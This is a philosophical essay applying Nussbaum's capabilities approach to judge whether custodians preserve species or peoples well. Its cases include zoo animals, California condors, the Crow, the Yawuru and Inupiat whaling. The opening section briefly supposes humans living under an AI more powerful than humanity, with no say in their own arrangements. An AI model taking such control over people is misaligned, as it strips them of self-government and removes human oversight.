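# The capabilities approach as a test of whether a species or people has been preserved well

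## The capabilities approach and the question it puts to preservation

The capabilities approach is a school of thought in political philosophy and development economics. Its proponents judge how well a life is going by what the person is able to do and be, rather than by income or contentment alone. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed it in 1979. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later used it to develop a theory of the minimum that justice requires, first for human beings and then for other animals. When one party controls whether another survives, her theory can also help in judging whether the first has preserved the second well or only kept it alive.

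A species or people can be kept alive and still lack important capabilities. An elephant in a zoo may have food, a veterinarian and protection from poachers, but never be able to walk further than its enclosure allows. The United States government forced various tribes onto reservations, where, as Clare Coffey recounts in The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, they lost their means of subsistence and came to depend on rations of flour, sugar, lard and canned meat. In a so far imaginary case, people living under an AI more powerful than humanity might have long lives, enough food and no wars, but no say in any of the arrangements.

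In each case, a custodian, meaning a party with decisive power over a population's conditions, keeps that population alive. A headcount is enough to determine whether the population has survived, but determining whether its members can still live as their kind lives requires another measure.

### From Sen's question to Nussbaum's minimum

Sen (1979) began by asking, in *Equality of What?*, what people who believe in equality should make equal. He tested the leading answers on the case of a disabled person who gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as somebody else does. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of satisfaction, gives each unit of income to whoever would gain the most satisfaction from it. The disabled person, already disadvantaged by the disability, therefore also gets less income. If satisfaction grew with the square root of income, for instance, the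 disabled person would get one fifth of the total income and the other person four fifths.

The philosopher John Rawls instead compared people by their holdings of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. On that measure, two people with equal holdings are equally well off, even if one of them is disabled. Equalising total satisfaction handles this case better at first, because the disabled person has less satisfaction and so has a claim to more income.

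Sen then changed the example so that the disabled person is as satisfied as anyone, because of a cheerful temperament, low expectations, or a faith that promises reward in the next life. Neither satisfaction nor goods now gives a reason to help, but the person still cannot move about. If the person still has a claim to help, Sen reasoned, it must rest on something else, which he called "basic capabilities": being able to move about, to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothing and shelter, and to take part in the life of the community. He argued that satisfaction and goods, even taken together, leave something out, not that happiness counts for nothing.

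That cheerful person is the important case for anyone judging a custodian, because even if a custodian supplies goods and the population is content with them, this does not show what its members are able to do.

Sen has mainly used capabilities to compare how people fare in different societies. He helped to shape the United Nations' Human Development Reports, which compare countries in this way, but he has never drawn up a definitive list of capabilities, and in the 1979 lecture he held that the weight of each one depends on the society. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, keeps Sen's question, which she phrases as "What is each person able to do and to be?", but uses it to judge whether a society is even minimally just. For that she needs an idea of human dignity, a list of the capabilities that a dignified life requires, and a threshold for each. She argued in *Capabilities as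 Fundamental Entitlements* that the idea of capability can support an account of justice only if someone specifies which capabilities matter most. Her aim is narrower than Sen's in another respect, because he thinks capabilities could ground a full assessment of a nation's quality of life, while she sets a minimum and says little about what justice requires above it.

Judging whether a species or people has been preserved well requires a minimum threshold of capabilities. If the only test is comparison, the custodian can choose the baseline, and almost any enclosure looks good compared with extinction. Setting a threshold means that someone has to list the capabilities and defend each one. Nussbaum accepts this and calls her own list a proposal that others may contest item by item.

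### Capability and functioning

A functioning is an actual doing or being, such as eating, voting, playing, enjoying good health or lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not one takes it. *The Capability Approach*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Robeyns and Byskov (2025), defines both terms in much the same way. Sen's standard illustration compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, so their functioning is the same, but the person who is fasting has the capability to eat.

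Nussbaum makes capabilities the goal of politics because she wants to leave people room to choose. A government should make its citizens able to be healthy and then let them decide how to live. She allows a few exceptions. A government may require children to attend school, since their capabilities as adults depend on it. It must also treat people with respect, and may not make decent treatment an option that they can buy or decline. She thinks nearly everyone who uses the approach would forbid slavery, even where a majority favoured it or the slave had signed a contract.

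In practice, an observer can see functionings but mostly has to infer capabilities. Nussbaum infers that people in the Indian state of Gujarat are able to vote from the fact that so many of them do, and she concedes that it is hard to proceed otherwise. The inference is riskier with a preserved population, because the custodian may have removed every alternative to what the members now do. Their behaviour would then be little evidence of their capabilities.

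Nussbaum also distinguishes three kinds of capability. *Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later development possible. *Internal capabilities* are what those faculties become through care, training and use, such as skill at sewing or the confidence to speak at a meeting. *Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with the outside conditions needed to use them. A citizen who has learned to argue about politics but whose government silences its critics has the internal capability without the combined one. Nussbaum thinks a decent society owes everyone combined capabilities, and should give people who start with less innate ability more help in reaching them.

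A custodian can therefore fail by keeping people from using a developed ability, which Nussbaum likens to imprisonment, or, worse, by stunting the ability itself. The first failure tends to lead to the second over time, because abilities usually grow through use and can fade without it. A wolf captured as an adult knows how to hunt but has nothing to hunt, and its grandchildren, born in the enclosure, may never learn how. Releasing them all would restore the captured wolf's combined capability but do much less for its grandchildren.

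### The ten central capabilities

Nussbaum lists ten "central capabilities" that a just political order must secure for every citizen, up to a threshold. This section describes bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment in full, because a custodian can most easily withhold these while keeping a population fed and healthy.

1. *Life.* Being able to live out a span of normal length, without dying early or sinking into a state that makes life no longer worth living.
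2. *Bodily health.* Being able to have good health, reproductive health included, with adequate food and shelter.
3. *Bodily integrity.* Being able to go freely from place to place; being safe from violent attack, including sexual assault and violence in the home; having opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and a choice about whether and when to reproduce.
4. *Senses, imagination and thought.* Being able to perceive, imagine and reason with the help of a proper education, to make and enjoy works of one's own choosing, to speak and worship freely, to have pleasures and to avoid pointless pain.
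5. *Emotions.* Being able to form attachments, to love and grieve, to feel longing, gratitude and justified anger, without fear or anxiety blighting one's emotional growth.
6. *Practical reason.* Being able to form one's own idea of what is good and to think critically about how to plan one's life. This carries with it protection for conscience and religious observance.
7. *Affiliation.* This has a personal and a civic side. People must be able to live with others and care about them, to take part in many kinds of social life and to imagine another's situation, which means protecting the institutions that sustain such ties, along with freedom of assembly and political speech. They must also have the social bases of self-respect: treatment as beings of equal worth, free from humiliation, and from discrimination by race, sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, caste, religion or national origin.
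8. *Other species.* Being able to live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world, and in some relation to them.
9. *Play.* Being able to laugh, to play and to enjoy recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment.* The political part is being able to take an effective share in the political choices that govern one's life, with a right to participate and with free speech and association. The material part covers property in land and movable goods, on equal terms with others; an equal right to seek employment; freedom from unwarranted search and seizure; and work in which one can use one's own practical reason and in which fellow workers recognise one another.

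Having more of one capability on the list does not make up for lacking another. Nussbaum gives the example of people who are comfortable, well fed and secure but whose government has violated their religious freedom. They still have a claim against that government. By the same rule, a custodian cannot make up for people's loss of political control by extending their lives.

Nussbaum thinks practical reason and affiliation must run through all the other capabilities. If people have enough to eat but no power to plan for their own health and nutrition, she writes, "they are being taken care of the way we take care of infants". A custodian might provide food, medicine and safety faultlessly and still, by Nussbaum's standard, provide them in the wrong form, because the people receiving them have no power to plan for themselves.

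Nussbaum defends including play partly by describing lives without it. Many women work a full day at a job and then do all the housework and caring, which leaves them no leisure and crowds out friendship, politics and health. She also values play for its own sake, because she sees the free use of the imagination as part of what makes a human life worthwhile.

### The extension to animals

The list was written for humans, so a judgement about elephants needs a reason to think that something like it applies to them. Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, an essay that accompanied her book *Frontiers of Justice*, starts from dignity. In 2000 the High Court of Kerala, in India, had called circus animals kept in cramped cages "beings entitled to dignified existence". Nussbaum agrees with the court and rejects the view that only human life has dignity. She draws on an intuition from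 Aristotle and the young Marx that it is a waste and a tragedy when a creature born with a valuable power never gets the chance to use it.

Which capabilities matter depends on the kind of creature. A child who cannot learn a human language has lost a great deal, because the child can flourish only as a human being, while a chimpanzee loses nothing by never learning one, because chimpanzees communicate well among themselves. Nussbaum calls this standard the species norm, an account of how a kind characteristically lives well. She insists that the norm is an ethical evaluation that we cannot simply copy from nature, where cruelty is also characteristic.

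Nussbaum's *Working with and for Animals* (2017) turns the headings of the human capabilities list into questions about each species, such as how the animal normally moves from place to place, what groups it forms, what it seeks to see, hear and smell, and what play is for it. Nussbaum drops freedom of the press but keeps the broad headings, including even political control. She argues that laws settle the conditions of animals' lives and that a human advocate can speak for them, as a guardian speaks for a person with a profound cognitive disability. The article also counts the confinement of apes and elephants in zoos among the familiar harms.

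*Justice for Animals*, Nussbaum's 2023 book, adds a definition of injustice. In the passage Coffey quotes, injustice centrally involves "wrongful thwarting", negligent or deliberate, that blocks a creature's "significant striving". Striving means pursuing something from one's own point of view, so Nussbaum's Los Angeles Times essay *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (2022) treats sentience as both necessary and sufficient for having claims of justice. The word "significant" excludes trivial goals. "Wrongful" implies that someone is answerable. A drought that kills an elephant harms it, but the elephant is wronged only if someone should have intervened. Because the definition includes negligence, a custodian can be unjust without being cruel.

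A 2016 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit illustrates such thwarting. The court held a Navy sonar programme unlawful, and the judges described how the noise could cause whales and other marine mammals to stop communicating, stop foraging, leave their calves or break off mating. The decision rested on a technical reading of the Marine Mammal Protection Act and gave whales no standing to sue, so it falls well short of endorsing Nussbaum's theory. In *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights*, she told McCordick she was struck that the court found harm in the disruption of a way of life, where other courts had looked for physical pain.

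Coffey doubts that the theory will persuade anyone who does not already share Nussbaum's intuitions about animals. Nussbaum relies heavily on wonder, the sense that a striving creature is someone and not something, and Coffey replies that people also wonder at rivers and at the roots of plants. This seems a fair objection to the theory's foundations. It matters less for preservation, because a custodian that sets out to preserve a kind has already granted that something about it is worth keeping, and the remaining dispute is over what that something is.

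### Pleasure, pain and likeness to humans

Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer use a simpler test, based on how much the animals suffer and how much they enjoy. Nussbaum gives them credit for taking animal pain seriously when most philosophers did not. One of her objections is that a sum or an average sets no minimum for each animal, so enough pleasure elsewhere can outweigh the misery of a few. She also thinks that free movement, company and play are different goods, each needed for itself, and that a single scale of feeling hides the lack of one of them. Another problem is adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what is available, so an animal born in a cage may not miss the life it never had.

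A utilitarian can reply that boredom and frustration are also forms of suffering, so utilitarianism can account for much of what is wrong with captivity. This reply works when the animal minds its situation. But Nussbaum claims that even comfortable immobility would be wrong for an elephant, a horse or a gorilla. The two views fundamentally disagree about whether a loss that nobody feels is still a loss. Custodians have a strong interest in the utilitarian answer, that it is not, when those in their care seem happy.

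They also differ over agency. Pleasure is a state that one might produce in a creature that does nothing. Nussbaum holds that most animals like doing things and that it matters to them to direct their own actions. Jamieson (2023), in *The right to strive in a changing world*, counts this respect for agency among the main achievements of *Justice for Animals*, because earlier writers concentrated on suffering and tended to neglect agency.

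On the other rival view, animals matter because they are like humans. The lawyer Steven Wise, of the Nonhuman Rights Project, sought legal rights for great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins on the ground that they are intelligent, self-aware and self-directing in ways that people recognise. Nussbaum thinks this is a poor reason for treating an animal well, and it gives pigs and chickens no claim to good treatment. It also draws attention to the wrong facts, such as apes' use of sign language, which Wise emphasised although apes sign for humans and not among themselves. If likeness to the powerful were the right test, humans in the keeping of an AI would have claims only so far as they resembled the AI. Nussbaum's test is based on the form of life of those in custody, whoever the custodian is.

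### The steps of the judgement

To apply the approach to a preserved population, a judge first has to decide whether to assess individuals or the group, such as each elephant or the species, or each member of a tribe or the tribe as a people. The judge then lists what members of that kind must be able to do and be, and sets a threshold for each item, below which the custodian wrongs an individual whatever else that individual enjoys. Some individuals will seem to reach a threshold when they have not, so the judge has to check whether an arranged activity is only standing in for the real one, and whether the population is content because it has forgotten what it lacks. The judge then states whether each individual is above the threshold on every item and, if not, which capability is missing and whose act or neglect has blocked it.

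## Deciding who is judged: individuals, a species or a people

A group can do well while its members do badly. A zoo, for example, may double its elephant herd while crowding the animals into pens. A tribe may also cease to exist as a tribe while the grandchildren of its last chief prosper in a city. When a group and its members fare differently, Nussbaum judges by the individual members. This protects them from being sacrificed for the group, but it also means that her test allows some extinctions.

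### Nussbaum's individualism

Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Beyond the Social Contract*, an earlier lecture version of the argument in *Frontiers of Justice*, that justice to animals should focus on the individual creature and the harm done when someone damages its powers. She attaches no importance to larger numbers as such. If species were dying out from causes unrelated to humans, their continuation would have "little moral weight as a consideration of justice", though it might matter aesthetically or in some other ethical way. *Frontiers* keeps this position and adds that a species may have scientific significance. But Nussbaum observes that species are in fact disappearing because people kill their members and damage their habitats. She considers this unjust to the individual animals that people shoot, starve or poison.

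She has held this view since. In *They can think, feel pain, love. Isn't it time animals had rights?*, an extract from *Justice for Animals*, Nussbaum (2023) writes: "Species as such do not suffer loss." In every extinction she finds suffering individuals, such as a polar bear starving on an ice floe or an orphaned elephant with no herd to care for it. Answering letters from Perry Link and another reader of the New York Review of Books, she added that no one can treat a species unjustly, although its members typically cannot flourish unless the species survives.

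This follows from her definition of injustice as the wrongful thwarting of a creature's striving. A species has no desires to thwart, whereas an individual tiger wants to hunt. It also fits her objection to utilitarian sums, since the good of a species would be another total for which a custodian might sacrifice individual members.

Species membership still matters to Nussbaum because it determines the norm by which a judge assesses each animal and gives the animal its company. Newbrook (2017) points out in *Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum’s Capabilities Approach* that the survivors in a shrinking population have fewer mates and companions, inbreed, and face a greater threat from disease. A government can therefore have reasons of justice to protect a species' habitat, for the sake of the animals now living in it. *Frontiers* compares this with the legal position of the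 Amish, a Christian community in the United States whose members won the right to take their children out of compulsory schooling two years early because their way of life depended on it. They won on the ground of religious freedom, which each believer holds, so the law protects the community through a right that belongs to individuals.

Other individualists have reached similar conclusions. Tom Regan, who argued for animal rights, thought that being among the last of its kind gives an animal no additional rights. Paul Taylor, who extended moral concern to every living organism, accepted that people can speak of a population faring badly, but took this to mean only that the median good of its members is low. Newbrook reports that Taylor also considered treating a species as a genetic lineage, which continues until the last organism carrying it dies. Until then, nothing makes the lineage itself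 better or worse off.

### A last generation and a freezer

Suppose a custodian looks after the last forty tigers, all past breeding age. They have room to roam, good food and a vet, and they die of old age. Every tiger reaches every threshold, so the custodian passes the test, but within twenty years the species is extinct. A set of lecture notes on *Frontiers of Justice* raises the question of whether such animals would have any claim to the special protection that an endangered species receives. On Nussbaum's account, they seem to have only the same claims as any other tiger.

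The details of the example matter. If the custodian had sterilised the tigers while they were young, they would have lost the chance to rear cubs, which is part of how a tigress characteristically lives, and the custodian might fail the test for that reason. Tigers live mostly alone, but the last elephant would end her life without a herd, below any reasonable threshold for affiliation, however kind her keepers. People might feel the harm sooner. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose a good deal of its point if we knew that nobody would come after us. A list of capabilities for individuals can take account of these effects on the last members, but it gives no grounds for finding a failure where there are no such effects, as with the old tigers.

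Now suppose the custodian keeps no living tigers, only a freezer full of tiger embryos and the means to revive them. The lineage continues. But an embryo in liquid nitrogen is not sentient, so on Nussbaum's view it has no claims of justice. The odd result is clearest with the test written out:

*For every living member of the population, and for every capability on the list, the member's level is at or above the threshold.*

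If a species or people has no living members, no member falls short, so the statement that every living member meets the standard is vacuously true. A custodian could therefore get a perfect score with no living members in its care, and one that found its animals hard to look after could improve its record by letting them die out.

The test therefore needs a separate survival condition, which Nussbaum does not supply: the population must have living members and a realistic prospect of further generations. The old tigers have no such prospect, and the freezer contains no living members. A judge should report survival and capabilities as separate results because, on Nussbaum's view, a custodian that leaves an animal below a threshold has wronged it, while one that fails the survival condition has not necessarily wronged anyone. Success on one should not make up for failure on the other, because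 a thriving lineage could then be used to excuse any number of miserable lives.

If a species has no claim to continue, there must be some other reason to count its survival. A custodian that has promised to preserve a kind has sufficient reason in that promise. The philosopher Lilly-Marlene Russow proposed a more general reason, that we value animals with certain admirable traits and want there to go on being creatures "like that". Her view explains why keeping only frozen embryos is disappointing, since nobody can admire the grace of an embryo. But it gives dull or ugly species little protection, and the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston complained that such reasons protect species only for human use. Newbrook prefers an appeal to good character. A person with the virtues of wonder and humility would be reluctant to end a lineage much older than humanity, even painlessly and even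 if the act wronged no animal. This account seems better for a custodian because it doesn't depend on what the custodian finds attractive.

### What the condors paid

A species' survival and the welfare of its individual members often conflict in captive breeding. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild California condor, a very large vulture, bringing all 27 surviving birds into captivity. Keepers took eggs from the nests so that pairs would lay again, and raised many of the chicks with hand puppets shaped like a condor's head. They began releasing birds in 1992. More than 500 condors are now alive, most of them in the wild.

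The condor programme was a great success by the survival condition, but for some years no condor could soar over open country, and most of the birds that benefited had not yet hatched. The lecture notes on *Frontiers of Justice* list the condor, the red wolf and the grey wolves returned to Yellowstone as cases where saving a species harms some or all of the animals involved, and raise the question of whether Nussbaum's approach could justify such measures. It could justify capturing the condors if capture was better for the birds themselves. This is plausible for many of them, since wild condors were dying of lead poisoning from bullet fragments in carcasses. It would not justify holding a healthy bird from a safe valley merely because the programme needed its genes.

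Cripps (2010), in *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World*, looks to the history of a case for a justification for killing animals to protect a native species. When Scottish landowners kill grey squirrels to save the native red ones, they are trying to repair an injustice that people caused by introducing the greys. Cripps thinks the capabilities approach can allow this if the killing is as painless as possible, because the greys, though innocent, are a severe threat to others. She finds captive breeding harder to justify. A tiger in an enclosure cannot live a full life, and if nobody can release it, concern for that tiger alone might even be a reason to kill it painlessly. The reason to keep it alive is to preserve the species, but that means feeding it other animals, which threaten nobody.

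Condors threatened nobody either, so the squirrel argument does not extend to confining them. Nussbaum's treatment of tragic choices fits their situation better. In her answer to Link, she asks whether both options in such a conflict involve doing wrong. If they do, she says, one should choose the less harmful, admit that it is still a wrong, and work towards a world in which nobody has to make that choice again. By this standard, capturing the condors would be defensible only alongside a serious effort to get the lead out of the carcasses. A breeding programme that goes on for decades while nobody repairs the habitat can no longer be defended this way.

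### The case for judging wholes

David Schlosberg, a theorist of environmental justice, thinks Nussbaum should extend her account to species and ecosystems. In work that Cripps quotes at length, he argues that they are "living entities with their own integrity", which can flourish in their own ways and have their own claim to recognition. He also points out that describing an animal's flourishing requires describing its environment. Nussbaum could accept this second point and still deny that anyone owes the environment justice for its own sake.

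Nussbaum and Schlosberg disagree sharply about predators. Nussbaum would like, in principle, to protect the gazelle from the tiger if someone could do so without causing greater harm. Schlosberg replies that flourishing happens in systems: "To be food for others is the essence of functioning for some beings." Cripps finds this convincing for gazelles as a species, which may well benefit when predators keep their numbers down, but quite implausible for the individual gazelle that the tiger catches. She compares the gazelles to ten people in a lifeboat that can hold nine. Each has an interest in someone going overboard, but none has an interest in being that person.

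Ecosystems are also hard to judge because they overlap and keep changing. A custodian that tried to keep each one at some threshold would have to decide where it begins and ends, and might end up trying to stop it from changing. Cripps, who is sympathetic to Schlosberg's project, suggests a more modest version, in which human institutions do at least a prima facie injustice to a species when they destroy or maim one of its populations. But she concludes that people designed theories of justice for conditions that don't hold in the natural world, because ecosystems depend on the sacrifice of individuals.

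*Can Species Have Capabilities, and What if They Can?* (Kortetmäki, 2018) gives a more definite account, in which a species is an evolutionary group with its own integrity. One of its central capabilities is adaptive capacity, the ability to respond to a changing environment by evolving. Including this capability improves the survival condition, whether or not it is a matter of justice. Frozen embryos cannot adapt, and a zoo population descended from a handful of founders may breed reliably for a century and still have little genetic variation with which to adapt to a new disease.

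Another argument for judging wholes rather than individuals starts from the non-identity problem, a puzzle about acts that affect who comes to exist. If climate change alters which animals mate and when, the animals born afterwards would not have existed without it, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off. Atkins (2024), in *Species’ Wellbeing, Counterfactual Comparative Harm, and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that it can still make the species worse off, because the species would have existed anyway. The puzzle is acute for custodians, since a breeding programme decides exactly who is born. A zoo could say of each tiger cub that its only alternative was never to exist. But Nussbaum's use of a threshold allows a reply that does not appeal to the species. She asks whether the cub can live as a tiger lives, rather than whether it is worse off than it would have been. If it cannot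 live that way, there is reason to fault the zoo that bred it.

Some critics would extend justice to individual living things that feel nothing. Katy Fulfer argued in 2013 that anything capable of a dignified existence can be a subject of justice, and Newbrook thinks a sapling's capability to take in water and light and become a tree may deserve some protection. In *Response to Alasdair Cochrane* and the replies to other critics printed with it, Nussbaum (2025) answers that plants have no plausible physical basis for subjective experience, and that botanists can explain what plants do without assuming they have it. She grants that people can harm a plant and have ethical duties towards the natural environment, but says these are not duties of justice. The dispute depends partly on what justice is. Pepper argues in *Delimiting Justice* that a recipient of justice must hold moral claims that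 others may enforce on its behalf.

The individualists have the stronger argument about species. Newbrook examines the claims that a species has a good of its own and finds that most of them restate concerns about its members, and that none explains what would be good about whatever is left once those concerns are set aside. Unlike a species, a sapling is a single organism, and water is good for it. Schlosberg and Kortetmäki have nevertheless identified facts about populations that examining individual animals would not reveal, and a judge who leaves those facts out may approve a population that is about to collapse.

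### What the Crow lost

It makes more sense to judge a people as a whole than to judge a species that way. The members of a people know that they belong to it. A people can make a treaty, decide where to camp, keep a law and teach a language, and a gazelle herd does nothing much like this. So the argument that species want nothing does not settle whether a people should be judged as a whole.

The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear examined the hardest kind of case, that of the Crow, in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow lived on the northern plains, in what is now Montana and Wyoming, by hunting buffalo and defending their hunting grounds against the Sioux and other rivals. In the 1880s, with the buffalo almost gone, they settled on a reservation, where the United States no longer let them fight other tribes. Near the end of his life, their chief, Plenty Coups, told his story to a white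 writer, Frank Linderman, but would say little about the time after the buffalo went, explaining that "after this nothing happened."

A good deal had happened, since Plenty Coups had farmed and gone to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear considers that the chief may have been describing depression, but takes seriously the stranger possibility that things had stopped counting as events in the Crow sense. A Crow warrior who planted his coup-stick in the ground during battle bound himself not to retreat past it. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the earth, but without battle nothing he did could count as planting a coup-stick. Ordinary acts such as cooking changed too, because a woman who made a meal was no longer helping her family to hunt and fight. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

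The Crow themselves survived. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that a storm flattened every tree but one, the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took the dream as advice to learn from the whites and ally with them. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, a confidence that something good would come even though the Crow did not yet have the concepts to describe it.

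Nussbaum's list can account for much of this loss. A combined capability requires both a trained ability and the outside conditions to use it. For a young Crow man in 1890, those conditions included buffalo, land and other people who recognised what he was doing. He had learned to plan a life but could no longer carry out the kind of plan he had learned to make. That is a failure of practical reason. It is also a failure of affiliation, because the standing he could earn among his people depended on deeds that were now impossible. Each Crow suffered this loss, so a judge can record it person by person.

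The individual list works less well for the grandchildren. Suppose that by 1950 every Crow had been able to choose among farming, teaching and a job in Billings, and had reached every threshold. A judge who looked only at individuals would find nobody wronged and would pass the custodian, even if no one still lived in a way that the Crow of 1850 would have recognised as Crow. This resembles the case of the old tigers, except that a way of life takes the place of a species. A survival condition for a people therefore has to require more than descendants. It should require that the members can still carry on a shared life they regard as theirs, and that they, rather than the custodian, decided how it changed.

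Some writers on development would call this a *collective capability*. Solava Ibrahim used the term in 2006, writing about self-help groups among the poor, for what people can achieve only by acting together. The term covers two kinds of case. An individual can speak Crow with neighbours but not alone, and Sen has preferred to treat such cases as individual capabilities that depend on society. Other things, such as signing a treaty or deciding who counts as a member, can be done only by the people as a group. Nussbaum's list is enough for the first kind, provided that the judge counts other people among the outside conditions. For the second, the judge must ask separately what the group can do, though the reason for asking is still that its members' lives go worse when it can do nothing.

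Going further and giving the group a claim against its own members is dangerous. Wichert and Nussbaum (2016), in *The Legal Status of Whales*, warn that the people who speak for a culture are usually its powerful men, while women, critics and those who left in disgust go unheard. They also take Lear's book as evidence that a people can reinvent its traditions without keeping every part of them. The Crow did this, and the practices they gave up included killing their neighbours, which no theory of justice should want to restore. But their success cannot excuse a custodian who destroys a people's way of life, because it shows only that some people can get through such destruction.

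### Indicators that the Yawuru chose

An outsider judging a people has to know what its shared life consists of, and may well get this wrong. The Yawuru, the traditional owners of the country around Broome in Western Australia, helped define how their own wellbeing would be measured, in work that Mandy Yap and Eunice Yu, who is Yawuru, described in 2016. Yap and Yu began with interviews in which Yawuru women and men said what a good life meant to them, and turned the answers into possible indicators. Yawuru groups then chose among the indicators and corrected them, and Yap and Yu used the result in a survey of the community.

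*Mabu liyan*, roughly a good feeling or a strong spirit, was central. The people interviewed described it as an inner state that depends on being right with one's family, community and country, meaning the land and sea to which the Yawuru belong. The indicators therefore included time spent with family, fishing and camping on country, knowledge of language and culture, and having one's rights respected, as well as health and income.

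The method is useful here because it measures a shared life through individuals. Each person answers alone, so the results can reveal a young woman whom nobody takes out on country, even when the average looks good. Yet many of the questions make sense only if there is a Yawuru community, and the answers would show if that community began to fall apart. The indicators do not settle every conflict, because they record what the Yawuru value, and a people may value something that harms others.

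### Whaling, where two claims meet

Indigenous whaling is the most difficult conflict of this sort, because individual people and individual whales both have claims under an individualist theory that includes animals. International agreements have allowed it since 1931, at first only for people who hunted for local consumption, in traditional boats and without firearms. The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling among its member states, has kept an exception for "aboriginal subsistence whaling", and in 1982 it described the needs this whaling meets as nutritional, subsistence and cultural.

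In Alaska the Inupiat hunt the bowhead, a large Arctic whale. A hunter whom Wichert and Nussbaum quote called the whale "the center of our life and culture" and compared taking and sharing it to the Eucharist and Passover. After the International Whaling Commission moved to ban the hunt in 1977, three expert panels studied the hunt. The nutrition panel found that Native Alaskans could meet their dietary needs in other ways, and only the cultural anthropology panel defended the hunt. In a survey used for a later United States submission, half the respondents connected whaling with a clean and sober life.

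Wichert and Nussbaum reject the cultural defence. They ask who belongs to the culture and whose voices within it count, and note that Greenland wanted its quota partly for meat that restaurants sold to tourists. Their main objection is that a practice has no authority just because it is old, since domestic violence is traditional too. They also say that cultures don't collapse when they drop something they once prized. Britain survived after it stopped persecuting gay people, though a famous judge had predicted otherwise. They allow that a people already under threat may need to hold on to the core of its way of life, but answer this point with the example of the Crow.

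That answer overlooks the fact that the British changed their own laws after arguing about them among themselves, whereas an outside body would have imposed the ban on the Inupiat. Their situation would then have been closer to that of the Crow in the 1880s than to that of Britain in the 1960s. *The Legal Status of Whales* also relies on the claim that the hunt endangers the bowhead, but the population off Alaska has grown while the Inupiat went on hunting. A 2011 survey put it at nearly 17,000, so the survival condition is no objection to the hunt.

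On Nussbaum's theory, the individual whale still has a strong claim. A bowhead can live for two centuries in the company of others. Harpooning it ends that life, and no growth in the population makes up for the loss. Wichert and Nussbaum quote two lawyers who remarked that nobody had asked the bowhead whether clubbing and harpooning it showed respect.

Some hunting meets a need that nothing else would. *Let Them Eat Hake?* (Milburn, 2025) points to a tension in *Justice for Animals*. Nussbaum accepts that some humans can realise important capabilities only by consuming certain animal products, so their entitlements conflict with those of animals. If a family in the Arctic would go hungry without the hunt, hunting and not hunting both involve a wrong, and her procedure for tragic choices applies. If the need is cultural, her theory seems to favour the whale, unless losing the hunt would push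 the hunters below a capability threshold of their own, as the Crow case suggests it might.

Nussbaum wants her list to rest on what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, an agreement that people with very different religions and philosophies can each reach for their own reasons. Cripps also points out that this consensus would have to include people who defend bullfighting, ritual slaughter or whaling, and they are unlikely to accept a list that forbids what they do. Nussbaum could instead claim that the list is simply true, but then she would lose the stability that she hoped consensus would bring. The consensus also could not include the animals themselves, since they cannot agree to anything.

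A judge can report honestly on a preserved people without resolving this. If the commission had permanently ended the hunt, a judge of how well the United States had preserved the Inupiat would have to record the ban as a loss to each of them, even if the judge believed that the whales' claim justified it.

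## Writing the list for a species

Judging whether an animal lives as its kind should requires a list made for that kind. Nussbaum's ten human headings are a starting point, but they are too general to apply directly. A beluga and a tiger both need to move freely, for example, but free movement is quite different for each. Nussbaum compares making an animal's list to writing a constitution. A country can use her human list as a template and fill it in to suit its own history. People who know a species well can do the same for that species, which gives them "a written basis for an unwritten constitution".

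### From ten headings to a set of entries

Nussbaum asks at least one question under almost every heading. Besides how the animal moves, what it seeks to perceive, what groups it forms and how it plays, she asks how long its kind normally lives in the wild, what physical condition a healthy one is in, and what people do that injures or invades its body. She also asks how poor its surroundings can be before keeping it there becomes unacceptable, and what it means for such an animal to live in crippling fear or depression, or without bonds. She asks how the animals communicate, what would humiliate one, whether they have meaningful relationships with other species, and which objects they use and need to control. She asks nothing specific under practical reason, but says that some species plan more than others and that every animal directs its own life with whatever powers of thought it has.

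Most of these are questions of fact. The philosopher Ramona Ilea points out that biologists can say whether an animal is solitary or social, and so whether affiliation belongs on its list. The evidence should come from the wild where possible, because an enclosure limits what animals can do.

Field study will always find more capacities than should go on the list. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the previous male's cubs. This is an important part of how he reproduces, but nobody would want a custodian to guarantee him the opportunity. Nussbaum keeps only the capacities that she judges both good and central to the animal's life. She does the same for humans, leaving out cruelty, despair and self-destruction even though they are common. Other capacities are harmless but not central. People have taught apes sign language and karate kicks, and she calls both "parlor tricks" because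 neither is central to how apes live.

The writer then has to word each entry as an opportunity. Anders Melin and David Kronlid object that a capability involves a reasoned choice, which animals cannot make, so a list for animals should contain functionings instead. In *Pushing the First Domino*, a law thesis on Canada's ban on keeping whales and dolphins, Bourgeois (2021) replies that this portrays animals as merely reacting to their surroundings. The reply seems right for most entries. A dolphin can choose the deep end of a bay over the shallow end without reflecting on its purposes, as long as it can get to both.

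### A list for whales and dolphins

Nussbaum wrote several papers on whales with her daughter, the animal rights lawyer Rachel Nussbaum Wichert. One of them, *Scientific Whaling?* (Wichert and Nussbaum 2017), lists intelligence, playfulness, aesthetic expression and social learning among the whales' capacities. In *Dolphins, Captivity and Cruelty*, the philosopher Thomas White (2022) writes an entry for nearly every heading on Nussbaum's list. Bourgeois sets out White's entries and uses Nussbaum's approach to assess the Canadian law. *The Marine Mammal Captivity Issue*, a review by the neuroscientist Marino (2014), contains much of the field evidence.

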